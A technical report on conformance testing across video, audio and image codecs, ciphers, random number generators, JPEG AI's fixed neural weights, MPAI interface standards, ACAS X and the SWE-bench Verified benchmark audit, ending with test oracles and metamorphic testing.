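A decoder can meet error limits measured on random blocks and still have trouble with particular pictures. In *Analysis and encoder prevention techniques for pathological IDCT drift accumulation*, Sullivan showed that drift can become severe where part of the picture is static and quantization is very fine. He suggested either a decoder transform that is more accurate or matches the encoder's, or an encoder that prevents the build-up. He attributed the problem mostly to encoders.

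A contribution to VCEG, the ITU's video coding experts group, noted that the old approach also burdened every manufacturer with finding its own design that met the limits. One remedy for the older standards was to publish a ready-made transform, as ISO/IEC's *Fixed-point 8×8 inverse discrete cosine transform and discrete cosine transform* (2008) does. If the encoder and decoder both use it, they round in the same way.

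H.264 eliminated rounding differences between decoders. Its decoding process uses only whole numbers and specifies every rounding step, so all correct decoders produce the same output. ISO/IEC's *Advanced Video Coding Conformance* (2003) gives this as the reason a decoder's samples must be identical to the reference. H.265 and H.266 kept exact decoding, but rounding has become a problem again in JPEG AI, an image standard whose decoder contains trained neural networks.

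### Tolerances in Opus and JPEG XS

Exactness has a price, since it forces all makers into the same arithmetic. Two newer standards accept some variation, and they measure it differently.

Opus is an audio codec for calls, games and music. *Definition of the Opus Audio Codec* (Valin, Vos and Terriberry, 2012) supplies test vectors, which are compressed files with the reference decoder's output for each. A conforming decoder must pass two comparisons with the reference decoder. The part that reads the bits keeps a running number that depends on everything read so far, and at the end this number must equal the reference decoder's exactly. The decoded sound only has to be close to the reference output.

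A tool called opus_compare tests whether a decoder's output is close enough to the reference. An early version, preserved in shithub's *opus*, ignored differences of a single step in a sample and set a separate threshold for each of 21 frequency bands, with stricter thresholds at low frequencies. The codec's makers had to choose how strict the tool should be, and at one point Valin loosened it in *Modifies the comparison tool to make it much more permissive*. The notes to docs.rs' *opus-decoder 0.1.1*, an independent decoder, describe the tool as a quality metric and warn that small differences between computers are normal.

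Opus is also unusual in that its reference decoder's source code defines the correct output and takes precedence over the English description where the two conflict. In H.266, the text defines the correct output and the reference software helps to check it. Opus' approach guarantees that a reference output always exists, but it also makes the reference decoder's mistakes part of the standard. When Opus' developers found some, the Internet Engineering Task Force had to amend the standard to correct the code, but left the English text unchanged. Some corrections changed the sound enough to need new test vectors. The old ones also remain valid, according to Opus' *Test Vectors*, so decoders with and without the corrections can both conform.

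JPEG XS compresses images with very little delay, for instance in live television. ISO/IEC's *JPEG XS, Part 4: Conformance testing* (2025) offers two grades. Strict conformance requires every decoded image to match its reference bit for bit. Relaxed conformance requires the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) between the two to reach a bound listed for each test image. For an image with one component and *b* bits per sample,

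PSNR = −10 log₁₀(*MSE* / (2ᵇ − 1)²),

where *MSE* is the mean square difference between the decoded image and the reference. One failure on one image fails the decoder at that grade. If a decoder has a fast mode and an accurate mode, the tester may use the accurate one, provided that he uses it for every image. The standard recommends mentioning the setting in the statement of conformance, and a buyer who intends to run the fast mode should look for it.

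Some of the bounds are 60 decibels. For 10-bit samples, which run from 0 to 1,023, this permits a mean square error of 1023² / 10⁶, or about 1.05, so a typical sample may be off by about one step. Because the bound applies to the average, an image of a million samples would still just pass if one sample were black where the reference is white and all the others were exact. The IDCT limits would reject such a decoder because they also cap the largest error.

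### Ciphers and random number generators

Ciphers are also fixed-function systems, and testers check them in much the same way as decoders. The Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) encrypts a 128-bit block under a secret key. Given the key 000102030405060708090a0b0c0d0e0f and the block 00112233445566778899aabbccddeeff, both written in base 16, a correct implementation must return 69c4e0d86a7b0430d8cdb78070b4c55a. NIST's validation programme for cryptographic algorithms uses many of these known-answer tests.

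NIST's cipher tests cover a tiny fraction of the possible keys and blocks. NIST chooses some tests to exercise particular parts of the cipher, such as its substitution table. Another test performs 100,000 encryptions in a chain, where each result becomes the next input and the key changes after every thousand. Ciphers are designed so that changing one input bit alters about half the output bits. An error anywhere in the chain will therefore almost certainly make the final result wrong.

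A source of random numbers may produce any output, so a tester has no known answer to compare it with, and the requirement has to be about probabilities. Eight tosses of a fair coin are as likely to give 00000000 as 10110100, and a tester can conclude very little from either. NIST's standard SP 800-90B (2018) states the requirement in terms of min-entropy, −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability of the most likely outcome. A fair coin has 1 bit of min-entropy per toss, and a coin that lands heads three times in four has about 0.415.

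The maker of such a source must describe the physical process that supplies the noise, explain why it is unpredictable and estimate its entropy. A laboratory then analyses a million consecutive raw samples, along with a thousand samples from each of a thousand restarts, in case the device tends to start the same way each time. Unless the samples appear to be independent and identically distributed, the laboratory applies ten entropy estimators and keeps the lowest result. The final figure may not exceed the maker's estimate.

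Examiners need the description of the design because statistical tests can fail to detect that a device generates no entropy. Suppose a device encrypts the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on with AES under a key fixed at the factory. Its output would appear random under all ten estimators, but anybody with the key could predict every bit.

A good source can also break after it has been sold, so SP 800-90B requires health tests that run for as long as the device does. One of them counts repetitions. For a source with *H* bits of min-entropy per sample and an accepted false-alarm probability *α*, it raises the alarm when the same value has occurred

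1 + ⌈−log₂ *α* / *H*⌉

times in a row. With *H* = 1 and *α* = 2⁻²⁰, about one in a million, that is 21 times. A second test looks for values that have become too common within a window of samples.

Most products use the raw noise only to seed a deterministic algorithm, which generates as many bits as they need. The algorithm has one correct output for a given seed, and NIST checks it against known answers. Certifiers therefore test the algorithm for exact output and reserve the design review and statistical tests for the noise source, which has no correct output.

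### Why a finite test convinces for a decoder

ITU-T themselves describe the H.264 tests as "non-exhaustive", yet engineers reasonably trust a decoder that has passed. The reasoning rests on three premises.

First, a reference output exists for every valid input, so the tester can compare outputs mechanically, sample by sample, without judging whether a picture is good enough. Ten seconds of high-definition video at 25 pictures a second contain about 780 million samples, and the tester checks all of them. Errors are also hard to miss, because the decoder builds later pictures from earlier ones and a wrong sample tends to spread.

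Second, test writers know the structure of the task, because the standard sets out the decoding procedure step by step. They can therefore write a stream for each branch. Suppose that the valid streams fall into classes *X₁*, …, *Xₖ*, such that a decoder that handles one member of a class correctly handles all of them correctly. Then *k* tests, one per class, would prove conformance. Real classes never fully meet this condition, because a mistake may appear only when two coding tools interact, and no suite can try every combination. Still, a suite that reaches every branch gives much better evidence than the same number of streams picked at random.

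The Pentium processor of 1994 illustrates the difference between random and targeted testing. A standard defines the correct result of dividing any two numbers, but the chip's lookup table for division was missing five entries. Intel estimated that about one in nine billion random divisions would go wrong. Random testing was therefore unlikely to find the fault, but tests aimed at each table entry would have found it.

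Third, the implementer and the test writers work from the same text, which connects the branches in the standard to the branches in the product. Without this connection, a maker could store the correct pictures for every test stream, recognise each stream by its checksum and play the pictures back. That decoder would pass every test but fail on real films. According to NIST's instructions for the AES tests, the tests are meant to catch accidental errors and would not expose deliberate misrepresentation. Codec tests also assume that the implementer is acting in good faith.

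The first premise is not enough without the other two. For a neural network trained to imitate an H.264 decoder, every stream would still have a reference output, but there would be no reason to expect the network's errors to correspond to branches in the standard.

### What passing leaves out

Even for these systems, conformance does not cover how good an encoder is. Two encoders can both conform although one needs twice as many bits for the same picture quality, so a buyer needs other measurements to compare them. ISO/IEC explicitly exclude tests of quality, speed and user acceptance from JPEG XS conformance.

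The tests also exclude robustness, or how well a decoder copes with a damaged image. The one small exception is that, for some image sequences, the tester removes the first image, on which the following ones depend, and checks that the decoder has recovered by the last. According to Suzuki, H.264 only recommends hiding the effects of lost data, so a decoder that freezes whenever the signal drops can still conform.

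The specification doesn't define a correct output for an invalid stream, so testers have nothing to compare a decoder's output against. But decoders often receive invalid streams, some of them from attackers. The IETF corrected several mistakes in the Opus reference decoder, which everyone else used to measure conformance. One of these mistakes, which the test vectors had not revealed, made the decoder read memory outside the packet when it received certain invalid packets.

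## Standards that fix a model's weights and standards that fix only its interface

The developers of Opus defined correct sound as the output of one program. A standards body can do the same with a trained model by publishing one set of weights as part of the standard, so makers no longer have to choose among the many models that training could have produced. JPEG AI, an image format published in 2025, does this for its decoder. Standards from Moving Picture, Audio and Data Coding by Artificial Intelligence (MPAI), a non-profit standards organisation, instead specify what a component does and the format of its results, and leave the choice of model to the maker.

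### Weights as part of the specification

ISO/IEC's *Information technology — JPEG AI learning-based image coding system* (2025) calls the decoder's trained parameters "an integral part" of the standard. They are too large to print, so ISO and the ITU offer them for download. The text defines the 43 operations that make up the networks, from average pooling to zero padding. Like earlier codec standards, it leaves the encoding process unspecified.

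A JPEG AI encoder turns a picture into an array of numbers, the latent tensor, and sends each number as a difference from a prediction. The decoder reads the differences from the bits (entropy decoding), adds the predictions to recover the latent tensor, and runs a synthesis network that turns the tensor back into a picture.

The JPEG AI standard has three synthesis networks, for devices of different processing power. *JPEG AI* (Ascenso, Alshina and Karabutov, 2025), a tutorial by members of the project, reports that the smallest decoder needs about 8,000 multiplications per pixel, the one meant for phones 23,000 and the largest 214,000. The three produce slightly different pictures from the same stream, so the correct picture depends on which decoder a maker claims to have built, unlike in H.264.

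The JPEG AI project also publishes its training code, which anyone with eight graphics processors can run. A new run would produce different weights, and a decoder that used them would not conform, even if its pictures looked better, because the standard specifies one set of trained weights and not the training procedure.

### Why one network must be exact

Entropy coding saves bits by giving likely values short codes. A value with probability *p* takes about −log₂ *p* bits, so one with probability 1/2 takes one bit and one with probability 1/32 takes five. In JPEG AI, a neural network estimates these probabilities. The encoder and decoder both run it and must get the same result, because the decoder can interpret the bits only with the probabilities the encoder used.

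A small example from Ascenso and colleagues helps to show why. An alphabet has four letters, where A has probability 5/8 and B, C and D have 1/8 each. Their coder packs the message AAABA into the single number 17. To decode a number *s*, the decoder divides it by 8 and looks at the remainder *r*. Remainders 0 to 4 mean A, 5 means B, 6 means C and 7 means D. The next number is

*s′* = ⌊*s*/8⌋ × *P* + *r* − *C*,

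where *P* is how many remainders belong to the letter and *C* is the first of them. Starting from 17, the decoder passes through 11, 8, 5 and 0, and reads A, A, A, B, A.

Suppose the decoder's network is slightly off for the first letter only, and gives A four remainders and B two. The number 17 still yields an A, but the next number is 2 × 4 + 1 = 9 instead of 11. Even with the right probabilities from then on, the decoder passes through 6, 0 and 0, and the message comes out as AACAA. The first letter is still decoded correctly, and the errors appear later. In a real stream, which is far longer, everything after the first error in the probabilities is unreliable.

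Such errors happen because, as with language models, rounding makes a sum depend on the order of the additions. In JPEG AI, the network's output selects a probability table, so a tiny difference can change the table only when the output is close to the border between two tables. But a twelve-megapixel photograph has about twelve million latent values, and using the wrong table for one of them is enough to corrupt the decoding.

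### Keeping the sums within the register

JPEG AI avoids the problem by running the entropy network in whole-number arithmetic. Adding whole numbers gives the same result in any order, as long as no sum is too large for the processor register that holds it. If a sum overflows, one processor may wrap around to a negative number while another stops at the largest value it can hold, and the two devices again get different results.

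A layer of the network computes sums of the form

*R* = *m₁t₁* + *m₂t₂* + … + *m_N t_N*,

where the *m*'s are weights and the *t*'s are inputs. The layer first clips every input so that its size is at most *d*. Each product then has a size of at most *d* times the size of its weight, and therefore

|*R*| ≤ *d* (|*m₁*| + |*m₂*| + … + |*m_N*|).

The sum reaches this bound if every input is at its limit and has the same sign as its weight. Ascenso and colleagues take *d* = 2¹⁶ and require |*R*| to stay below 2³², so the absolute values of the weights must add up to less than 2³² / 2¹⁶ = 2¹⁶, or 65,536.

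Under this limit, a filter that covers 3 × 3 positions in 160 channels has 1,440 weights whose average size must stay below about 45, although an 8-bit weight can be as large as 128. The limit can be tighter in practice. A signed 32-bit register only holds numbers up to about 2³¹, which halves the permitted total, and the constant that the layer adds to each sum must fit too.

The bound holds for every possible input, which no finite test suite could establish. It depends only on the weights, which the standard fixes, so adding them up once gives the bound for every manufacturer's decoder that follows the specified arithmetic. If each manufacturer trained its own network, each would need its own proof, and a new one after every retraining.

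### What a JPEG AI decoder has to match

Ascenso and colleagues describe three points at which a tester compares a decoder with the reference. After entropy decoding, the error must be zero. After the decoder has added the predictions, the mean square error in the latent tensor must stay below a limit. After the synthesis network, the error in the picture must stay below a looser limit.

The looser limit lets chip makers run the synthesis network in whatever arithmetic suits their hardware. The limit on the latent tensor is meant to let the project add more networks later, for instance to detect objects without first reconstructing the picture. These networks need the same tensor on every device.

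The project also set a limit on how much the results may differ between platforms, and it expressed this limit as a BD-rate (Bjøntegaard delta rate), the usual way of comparing two codecs. An engineer encodes the same pictures at several settings and plots quality against the number of bits, which gives one curve per codec. If codecs A and B need *R_A(Q)* and *R_B(Q)* bits to reach quality *Q*, then over a range of qualities from *Q₁* to *Q₂*

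BD-rate = exp( 1/(*Q₂* − *Q₁*) ∫ ln(*R_B(Q)* / *R_A(Q)*) d*Q* ) − 1.

BD-rate is the average percentage change in the number of bits that B needs for the same quality. A BD-rate of −20% means that B needs a fifth fewer bits on average.

When two devices decode the same stream, one picture may be slightly worse. The BD-rate expresses that loss as the percentage of extra bits an encoder would need to make up for it. JPEG AI permits about 0.5% between a CPU and a GPU, or one kilobyte for a 200-kilobyte picture. This limit applies to the average, so a decoder could meet it even if one picture in a test set of fifty lost 20% and the others nothing, because the mean would be 0.4%.

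Even this modest requirement was hard to meet at first. When the project called for proposals, ten teams submitted codecs and then decoded one another's streams. A proposal passed this cross-check if the proposer's and checker's results differed by less than 0.5% and no decoder crashed. Five of the ten passed, including the three that compressed best, so teams did not have to give up compression to pass. The failures included a proposal that compressed slightly better than H.266.

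### The cost of making the whole picture exact

JPEG AI could have required exact pictures, as H.264 does. In *Quantized Decoder in Learned Image Compression for Deterministic Reconstruction*, Koyuncu, Solovyev and colleagues (2024) measured the trade-offs of such a requirement. Using an earlier version of JPEG AI's test software, they encoded fifty pictures on a GPU and decoded them on a CPU. They then converted progressively more of the decoder to integer arithmetic and compared its output with the encoder's reconstruction.

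| Networks running in whole numbers | Mean square error between the devices | Extra bits for equal quality |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20,800 | 0 |
| Entropy network only | 0.000000002 | 0.00% to 0.23% |
| Whole decoder, 16-bit weights | 0 | 0.46% to 0.78% |
| Whole decoder, 8-bit weights | 0 | 6.98% to 7.86% |

The last column gives a range because quality was measured in two ways. The error in the first row is summed over three colour components. For samples from 0 to 255, it corresponds to a typical error of about 83 steps, which ruins the picture. Converting only the entropy network removes nearly all of this error.

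With 16-bit weights, an exact picture takes less than 1% more bits, which is little compared with JPEG AI's advantage over H.266. Ascenso and colleagues put that advantage at 12% to 24%, depending on the decoder. But Koyuncu and colleagues point out that graphics processors speed up whole-number arithmetic only for 8 bits or fewer, so makers would gain little speed from 16-bit weights. With 8-bit weights, an exact picture takes enough extra bits to cancel a large part of JPEG AI's advantage.

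In a single photograph, the remaining difference is invisible, so tolerating it seems reasonable. In a video, it could accumulate from frame to frame, as rounding errors did in the old standards. Koyuncu and colleagues identify video and medical images as the cases where exactness would be worthwhile.

None of these comparisons tests whether the weights are any good, which the project had to judge before it fixed them. More than a hundred people recruited online rated decoded pictures from the proposals beside the originals, and the project computed seven quality measures, which gave conflicting results. At equal quality, the smallest decoder needs 31% fewer bits than H.266 if quality is measured by MS-SSIM, which was also part of the training objective, but 7% more if it is measured by VIF. By choosing the weights, the committee also chose between such measures for everyone who uses the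 format.

### Fixing the interface instead

MPAI builds applications out of modules, such as a speech recogniser that passes its text to a translator. A standard specifies each module's function, the formats of its input and output, and how the modules connect, so that a buyer can replace one maker's module with another's. A module may be a neural network or an ordinary program, and two conforming modules will usually give different outputs, because the standard leaves the architecture and training data open.

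MPAI divides testing into conformance and performance. Conformance means that an implementation is technically correct, and is judged yes or no. Performance is graded and means how well the implementation works, including its reliability, robustness, replicability and fairness.

In the MPAI (2021) scheme, a non-profit distributor called the MPAI Store tests conformance and gives a Level 2 label to products that pass. For Level 3, a separate, appointed assessor must also grade the product's performance above a minimum. An assessor may make such products but may not assess its own. The assessment stays confidential unless the assessor and the maker decide otherwise, so a buyer may see the label but not the evidence for it.

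One of MPAI's examples is a module that takes in speech and outputs the text and the speaker's emotion. MPAI defined conformance as producing Unicode text and an emotion from a standard list. It acknowledged that this helps a user very little if the text hardly resembles the speech, or if the module labels a happy speaker as angry. Requiring perfection would be unrealistic because every recogniser makes mistakes. A tester could set a maximum word error rate for the text. There was no established measure for emotions, so MPAI considered using human judges, training a network to measure the distance between emotions, or defining a space of emotions with distances in it.

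The tests that followed in MPAI's *Multimodal Conversation* (2024) include none of these. The tester plays recordings of happy, angry and neutral speakers. The recognised text must be valid Unicode, and the emotion must come in a file with the prescribed fields, but the field that names the emotion may be empty. The testers know which emotion each recording is supposed to express, yet a recogniser that wrote the same word for every recording and left the emotion blank would pass. The document explicitly leaves performance to a separate specification.

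Here *S(x)* contains every well-formed output, whatever the speaker said. Such a test is still useful, because a translator can read the text from any recogniser that passes. But a hospital cannot learn from a certificate based on this test whether the software transcribes doses correctly.

### Nine companies and a reference prediction

MPAI's *Compression and Understanding of Financial Data* (2021) has a much stricter test for software that predicts whether a company will default on its debts within 36 months. One module calculates financial ratios from the company's accounts, another rates its governance, and a third, typically a neural network, predicts the probability of default. A further module adjusts for risks such as earthquakes and cyberattacks.

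The tester runs the modules on data from nine companies and compares the outputs with reference files. No value from a tested module may differ from the reference by more than 0.01. Each module receives its input from the reference files, so errors in one module don't affect the next. In a final test, the tester runs the workflow from start to finish, and the permitted error is 8%.

It is unclear whether the 8% limit is relative or in percentage points. If the reference probability is 0.10, a relative limit lets the workflow output at most 0.108, which is stricter than the limit for a single module, while a limit in percentage points allows up to 0.18. Two testers could therefore reach different verdicts on the same product.

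A reference output makes sense for the financial ratios, because the accounts and the formula determine each ratio, and a program that gets another number has made a mistake. No such formula gives the correct probability of default. The reference values for that probability are predictions, presumably from MPAI's own software, and a rival network's outputs may differ from them because it predicts better.

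Suppose the reference network gives each of 100 similar companies a 10% probability of default, a rival gives each of them 30%, and 30 of them default, as the rival predicted. A common score for such predictions is the average squared difference between the prediction and the outcome (1 for a default, 0 otherwise), so lower is better. The reference network scores 0.3 × 0.9² + 0.7 × 0.1² = 0.25 and the rival scores 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21. Yet if one of these companies were among the nine, the rival would fail by a wide margin and a copy of the reference network would pass.

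It is possible to say exactly what a pass proves. Let *p* be a company's true probability of default, *r* the reference prediction and *q* the rival's. If *q* and *r* differ by at most 0.01, then

|*r* − *p*| − 0.01 ≤ |*q* − *p*| ≤ |*r* − *p*| + 0.01.

On these nine companies, the rival is at most 0.01 better or worse than the reference network. This shows that the rival is accurate only if someone has shown that the reference predictions are accurate. Otherwise, the test measures only how closely the rival resembles the reference. The test also doesn't show how the rival would perform on a tenth company, because a program that stored the nine answers would pass.

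MPAI's *Compression and Understanding of Industrial Data* (2021), which covers performance assessment for the same application, tests only for bias by region and industry, so it does not fill this gap. The assessor computes the average probability of default with and without information about companies' locations and industries, and the two averages must differ by less than 2%. A network that raised the probability for every northern company by ten points and lowered it for every southern one by ten would pass if there were equal numbers of each.

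The assessor also couldn't check the predictions against events, because the accounts have to run up to the year of the assessment and the 36 months have not yet passed. Accounts from four years earlier would allow such a check. Currently, a product can pass both procedures without anyone comparing any prediction with what happened to the company.

The test therefore leaves the architecture open, as an interface standard should, but ties the outputs to one particular network. A maker who wants to be sure of passing has good reason to imitate that network.

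### Aircraft collision avoidance

Fixed weights suit an image format because the encoder and decoder mainly need to agree. Many other sets of weights would have worked as well, provided everyone used the same ones. ACAS X, a family of collision-avoidance systems for aircraft, is a harder case because it matters a great deal which advice the system gives.

ACAS X tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Its predecessor, TCAS, follows rules that engineers wrote by hand. For ACAS X, engineers instead wrote a probabilistic model of how aircraft move and how pilots respond, and assigned costs to outcomes, with a very high cost for a collision and a small one for an unnecessary alert. A computer then worked out the expected cost of each piece of advice *a* in each situation *s*:

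*Q(s, a)* = *c(s, a)* + Σ *P(s′ | s, a)* min *Q(s′, a′)*.

Here *c* is the immediate cost, *P(s′ | s, a)* is the probability that situation *s′* comes next, the sum is over all situations that could follow, and the minimum is over the advice *a′* available in *s′*. The results fill a large table. For vertical advice, a situation consists of a few numbers, such as the difference in altitude, how fast each aircraft is climbing, and the time left. The equipment on board estimates the situation, looks up the costs and gives the advice with the lowest cost.

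Like a set of weights, the table was produced by optimisation, and nobody wrote a rule for when to climb. It was computed from a model of flight rather than from examples, but a different model or cost function would have produced a different table. The standard includes the table itself, so manufacturers do not each optimise their own.

Part of the benefit is the same as in compression. If one aircraft climbs, the other should not climb too, and designers can ensure this more easily when they know how both systems decide. A benefit not found in compression is that analysts can study the table in a very large number of simulated encounters and, because every manufacturer uses it, their findings apply to all of the equipment. If each manufacturer had its own table, analysts would have to repeat the work for each table and for every pair that might meet.

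But agreement with the table does not show that the advice is safe. If the table recommends a climb where only a descent avoids a collision, a conforming unit recommends the climb. Conformance tests can show that a unit looks up the right numbers, but showing that those numbers are safe requires separate evidence from simulation and flight tests. That evidence is only as good as the model of how aircraft and pilots behave. The unit must also estimate the situation correctly from its sensors, because even a perfect table can give bad advice if an aircraft's estimated position is wrong.

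So fixing the artefact can work outside compression, at least where a few numbers describe the situation and experts can model what happens next. Speech meets neither condition, because no table could hold an entry for every possible recording and no equation predicts what a doctor will say. A standard could still fix a speech recogniser's weights, and testers could check that copies match them, but showing that the recogniser transcribes doses correctly would be much harder than showing that a table keeps aircraft apart.

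### What fixed weights cost

A maker who finds better weights for a JPEG AI decoder cannot use them and still conform. The improvement has to wait for a new edition of the standard, and the existing one took from 2019 to 2025 to develop and publish. An encoder prepares its stream for particular weights, so a decoder with a different entropy network could not read it. If a new edition changed this network, devices would have to store both the old and new weights to read old pictures as well as new ones.

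JPEG AI reduces this problem by leaving the encoder unspecified. Ascenso and colleagues note that an encoder can even adapt to each picture. They also describe a weakness that a different encoder could repair. When they encoded and decoded two test pictures ten times in a row, as may happen when people forward a photograph, the quality fell by 14 and 15 decibels, meaning that the mean square error grew by a factor of 25 to 32. The project then trained an encoder on pictures that had already been encoded repeatedly. Makers can adopt a better encoder at once, as long as it works with the decoder's existing weights. If the fault lay in those weights, every conforming decoder would have it.

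When a standard fixes a model's weights, any flaw in them is part of the specification. A maker cannot correct the flaw and still conform, and can cite a valid certificate in defence of leaving it in. Products from different makers, which might otherwise fail on different inputs, all fail on the same ones. This uniformity has some benefit, because a flaw found in one product is known to be in all of them, and one warning can serve all users.

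Under an interface standard, makers can correct a flaw as soon as they find it, but buyers have to check for themselves how good each product is and whether an update has made it worse. A hospital choosing dictation software would probably prefer this to a standard that fixes the weights, under which a recogniser that misheard a drug name would do so in every hospital until the next edition. But the hospital would need to test the software on its own doctors' recordings before relying on it.

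## Where conformance testing fails when several behaviours are allowed

A hospital that tests dictation software on its own doctors' recordings has to decide which transcripts to accept. If it accepts only its typist's wording, it will reject good software, and if it accepts too many other wordings, it will buy bad software. Both mistakes are easier to make when the specification allows many different transcripts.

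### Sound and exhaustive test suites

Testing theory describes the two mistakes with two properties of a conformance test suite. A suite is sound if it never rejects a conforming system. It is exhaustive if it rejects every system that does not conform. For every system *f*:

- Sound: if *f* conforms, *f* passes.
- Exhaustive: if *f* passes, *f* conforms.

Soundness and exhaustiveness are each easy to get without the other. A suite that contains no tests is sound, and a suite that fails every system is exhaustive. Testers usually insist on soundness, so that a failure proves the system doesn't conform, and accept that some faulty systems will pass.

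Soundness is easy to achieve when the specification fully determines the output, because a tester who compares outputs with the correct reference cannot reject a correct one. When *S(x)* has several members, the pass criterion must cover all of them. Let *A(x)* be the set of outputs that the tester accepts for input *x*. The suite is sound if *S(x)* ⊆ *A(x)* for every test input. To be exhaustive, it needs *A(x)* ⊆ *S(x)*, a test for every *x* in scope and, if the system can respond differently to the same input, enough repetitions to produce every possible response.

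A finite test suite can sometimes be exhaustive even though the system could run forever. Van den Bos, Janssen and Moerman (2018) construct suites that catch every faulty implementation with at most a given number of internal states, provided that the tests are run fairly, so that repetition eventually brings out each possible response. To see why limiting the number of states helps, suppose a device with one button must print 0 at every press, and what it prints depends only on its internal state. If it has *n* states, it visits every state it can reach within the first *n* presses, so if it prints 0 each time, it always will. Without a limit on the number of states, it could print 0 a million times and then print 1.

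A speech recogniser also has a finite number of states, but too many to test. If it keeps 1,000 16-bit numbers in memory while it processes audio, it can be in 2¹⁶⁰⁰⁰ states, a number with more than 4,800 digits.

### Tests that reject correct programs

Unsound tests can go unnoticed for years, as happened with SWE-bench, a benchmark released in 2023 for language models that write software. SWE-bench gives a model the code of an open-source project and a description of a reported problem, and the model has to change the code to solve it. The problems and tests come from the histories of 12 Python projects, so each problem already has a human fix. Some tests fail on the old code and should pass once the problem is solved, while others check that the change has not broken anything else. The model does not see the tests, and its change has to pass all of them.

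In this report's terms, the problem description is the specification and *S(x)* contains every change that solves the problem. The human fix is one member of *S(x)*. People wrote the tests to go with that fix, so the tests may also require behaviour specific to it.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports how often this happened. In 2024, the company had three engineers review each of 1,699 SWE-bench problems and kept 500 that seemed fair, which became SWE-bench Verified. For the new audit, OpenAI selected the 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. At least 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%) had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions.

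In 49 of the 82 problems, the tests were too narrow, meaning they enforced implementation details that the description left open. In one, a tool that draws diagrams of programs ignored certain notes about data types. The human fix added a function called `get_annotation`, which the description does not mention. The tests import a function of that name, so a correct fix that calls it something else, or needs no such function, fails before the tests check its behaviour.

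In another 26 cases, the tests were too wide, checking for functions that the description did not request. One description concerns a mathematical routine that misses the solution *x* = 0 of *xⁿ* = *a* mod *p* when *p* divides *a*. The human fix also dealt with two other problems, and the tests cover all three. OpenAI found that models often solved the problem described but failed on the other two.

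The 59.4% applies only to the audited problems. The audit chose problems that o3 had failed, and good models tend to fail problems with unfair tests, so flawed problems were more likely to be included. But the 82 flawed problems alone make up 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. If a program could pass them only by luck or from memory, a perfect programmer without either would score at most 83.6%. The best score that developers had reported was 80.9%, so the benchmark could measure hardly any further improvement in skill.

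The projects are public, and every model that OpenAI checked could reproduce parts of some descriptions or human fixes from memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. For one of these, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only` that the description does not explicitly specify, and the model's written reasoning referred to the parameter's presence in a later version of the software. Besides lowering scores, an unsound test can therefore favour systems that have seen the reference over systems that solve the problem in their own way, much as MPAI's test for default predictions favours copies of the reference network.

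OpenAI has an interest in blaming the tests, because its models are among those that failed them. But it also published evidence against its own model, and readers can easily check the two examples because the descriptions and tests are public.

The best reply is that test writers can avoid this failure by checking what a program does rather than how, and by putting any name that matters in the specification. They can also try the tests on several correct solutions by people who have not seen the reference solution. If a test rejects 30% of correct solutions, the chance that five independent ones all pass is 0.7⁵, or about 17%, so trying five gives about an 83% chance of exposing the fault. That chance may be lower in practice, because engineers with similar training may make similar choices.

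The remedy is expensive and has not worked very well. In 2024, three engineers reviewed each problem, but they missed the flaws that six engineers found later. OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, in February 2026. The website NeuronFeed reports that OpenAI later audited it and found serious faults, including overly strict tests, in about 30% of its 731 public tasks. For one of its own benchmarks, OpenAI uses trained reviewers to grade the work as a whole. Reviewers can recognise a good solution that no test writer expected, but they may disagree with each other, which makes a certificate harder to defend.

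### When nobody knows the right answer

The SWE-bench testers had at least one correct answer for each problem, but many testers have none. A test oracle is any means of deciding whether an output is correct. ISO/IEC's *Software and systems engineering* (2020), a guide to testing AI-based systems, calls the difficulty of finding one the main challenge in such testing.

Lecture slides from COINSE, a software engineering research group, give two reasons why an oracle may be missing. Some programs are written to answer questions that nobody can answer yet, such as whether a company will default within three years. Others produce more output than anybody has time to check. A person can check a dictated letter by listening to the recording, but if 200 doctors each dictate for an hour a day, checking everything takes 200 hours of listening a day.

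The computer scientist Elaine Weyuker observed in 1982 that testers can often tell that a result is wrong without knowing the right one. DevelopSense, a website on software testing, gives the example of a program that calculates cosines. A cosine lies between −1 and 1, so an output of 4.2 must be wrong.

Testers have developed several substitutes for an oracle, which is a means of deciding whether an output is correct. One is to watch for crashes, which hardly any specification permits. Another, back-to-back testing, runs two programs on the same input and compares their outputs. This works well when only one output is correct, but if one speech recogniser writes "ten thirty" and another writes "10:30", they disagree though neither is wrong. Two recognisers trained on similar recordings may also agree because they make the same mistake.

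Metamorphic testing needs only one program. The tester changes an input in a way that should have a known effect on the output, and then checks whether it did. For the hospital's dictation software, one such relation is that playing a recording slightly more quietly should not change the dose. The tester takes recordings *x*, makes a quieter copy *g(x)* of each, and checks that

*dose*(*f(x)*) = *dose*(*f(g(x))*).

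If the two doses differ, at least one is wrong, so a tester can detect an error without knowing what the doctor said. The table shows some possible results when the doctor says "fifteen milligrams".

| Original recording | Quieter copy | Same dose? | What is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 mg | 50 mg | No | The second transcript is wrong |
| 15 mg | fifteen milligrams | Yes | Both are right |
| 50 mg | 50 mg | Yes | Both are wrong |
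| (nothing) | (nothing) | Yes | Both are wrong |

The second row shows why the relation must compare doses. A test that compared the texts letter by letter would be unsound, because it would reject a recogniser for output that the specification allows.

The last two rows show what the test misses. Suppose the software gets 40 doses wrong over 1,000 recordings at normal volume, then repeats those 40 mistakes exactly on the quieter copies and makes 20 new ones. The test reports only the 20 pairs with new mistakes and omits the 40 mistakes that doctors would meet every day. The language model that kept recommending tetracycline to a pregnant woman, however the researchers ordered the options, would also pass this kind of test.

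Adding more relations of the same sort does not solve this. Suppose one recogniser is perfect and a second is identical except that it swaps 15 and 50 in its output. Two doses agree in the second recogniser's output exactly when they agree in the first's, so any test that only checks whether doses agree gives both recognisers the same verdict, on any number of recordings.

A single correctly labelled recording of "fifteen milligrams" is enough to tell them apart. Metamorphic testing is therefore best used to extend a small set of known answers. If the transcript of a recording is known to have the right dose, and the dose stays the same on twenty copies with different volumes and background noises, then all twenty doses are right too, and somebody had to listen only once. But twenty copies of one sentence don't test whether the system transcribes other drugs correctly. The labels can also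 be wrong. ISO/IEC's 2025 specification for testing AI systems notes that "ground truth", the usual term for such labels, does not always correspond to the real-world value.

### Requirements about the pattern of outputs

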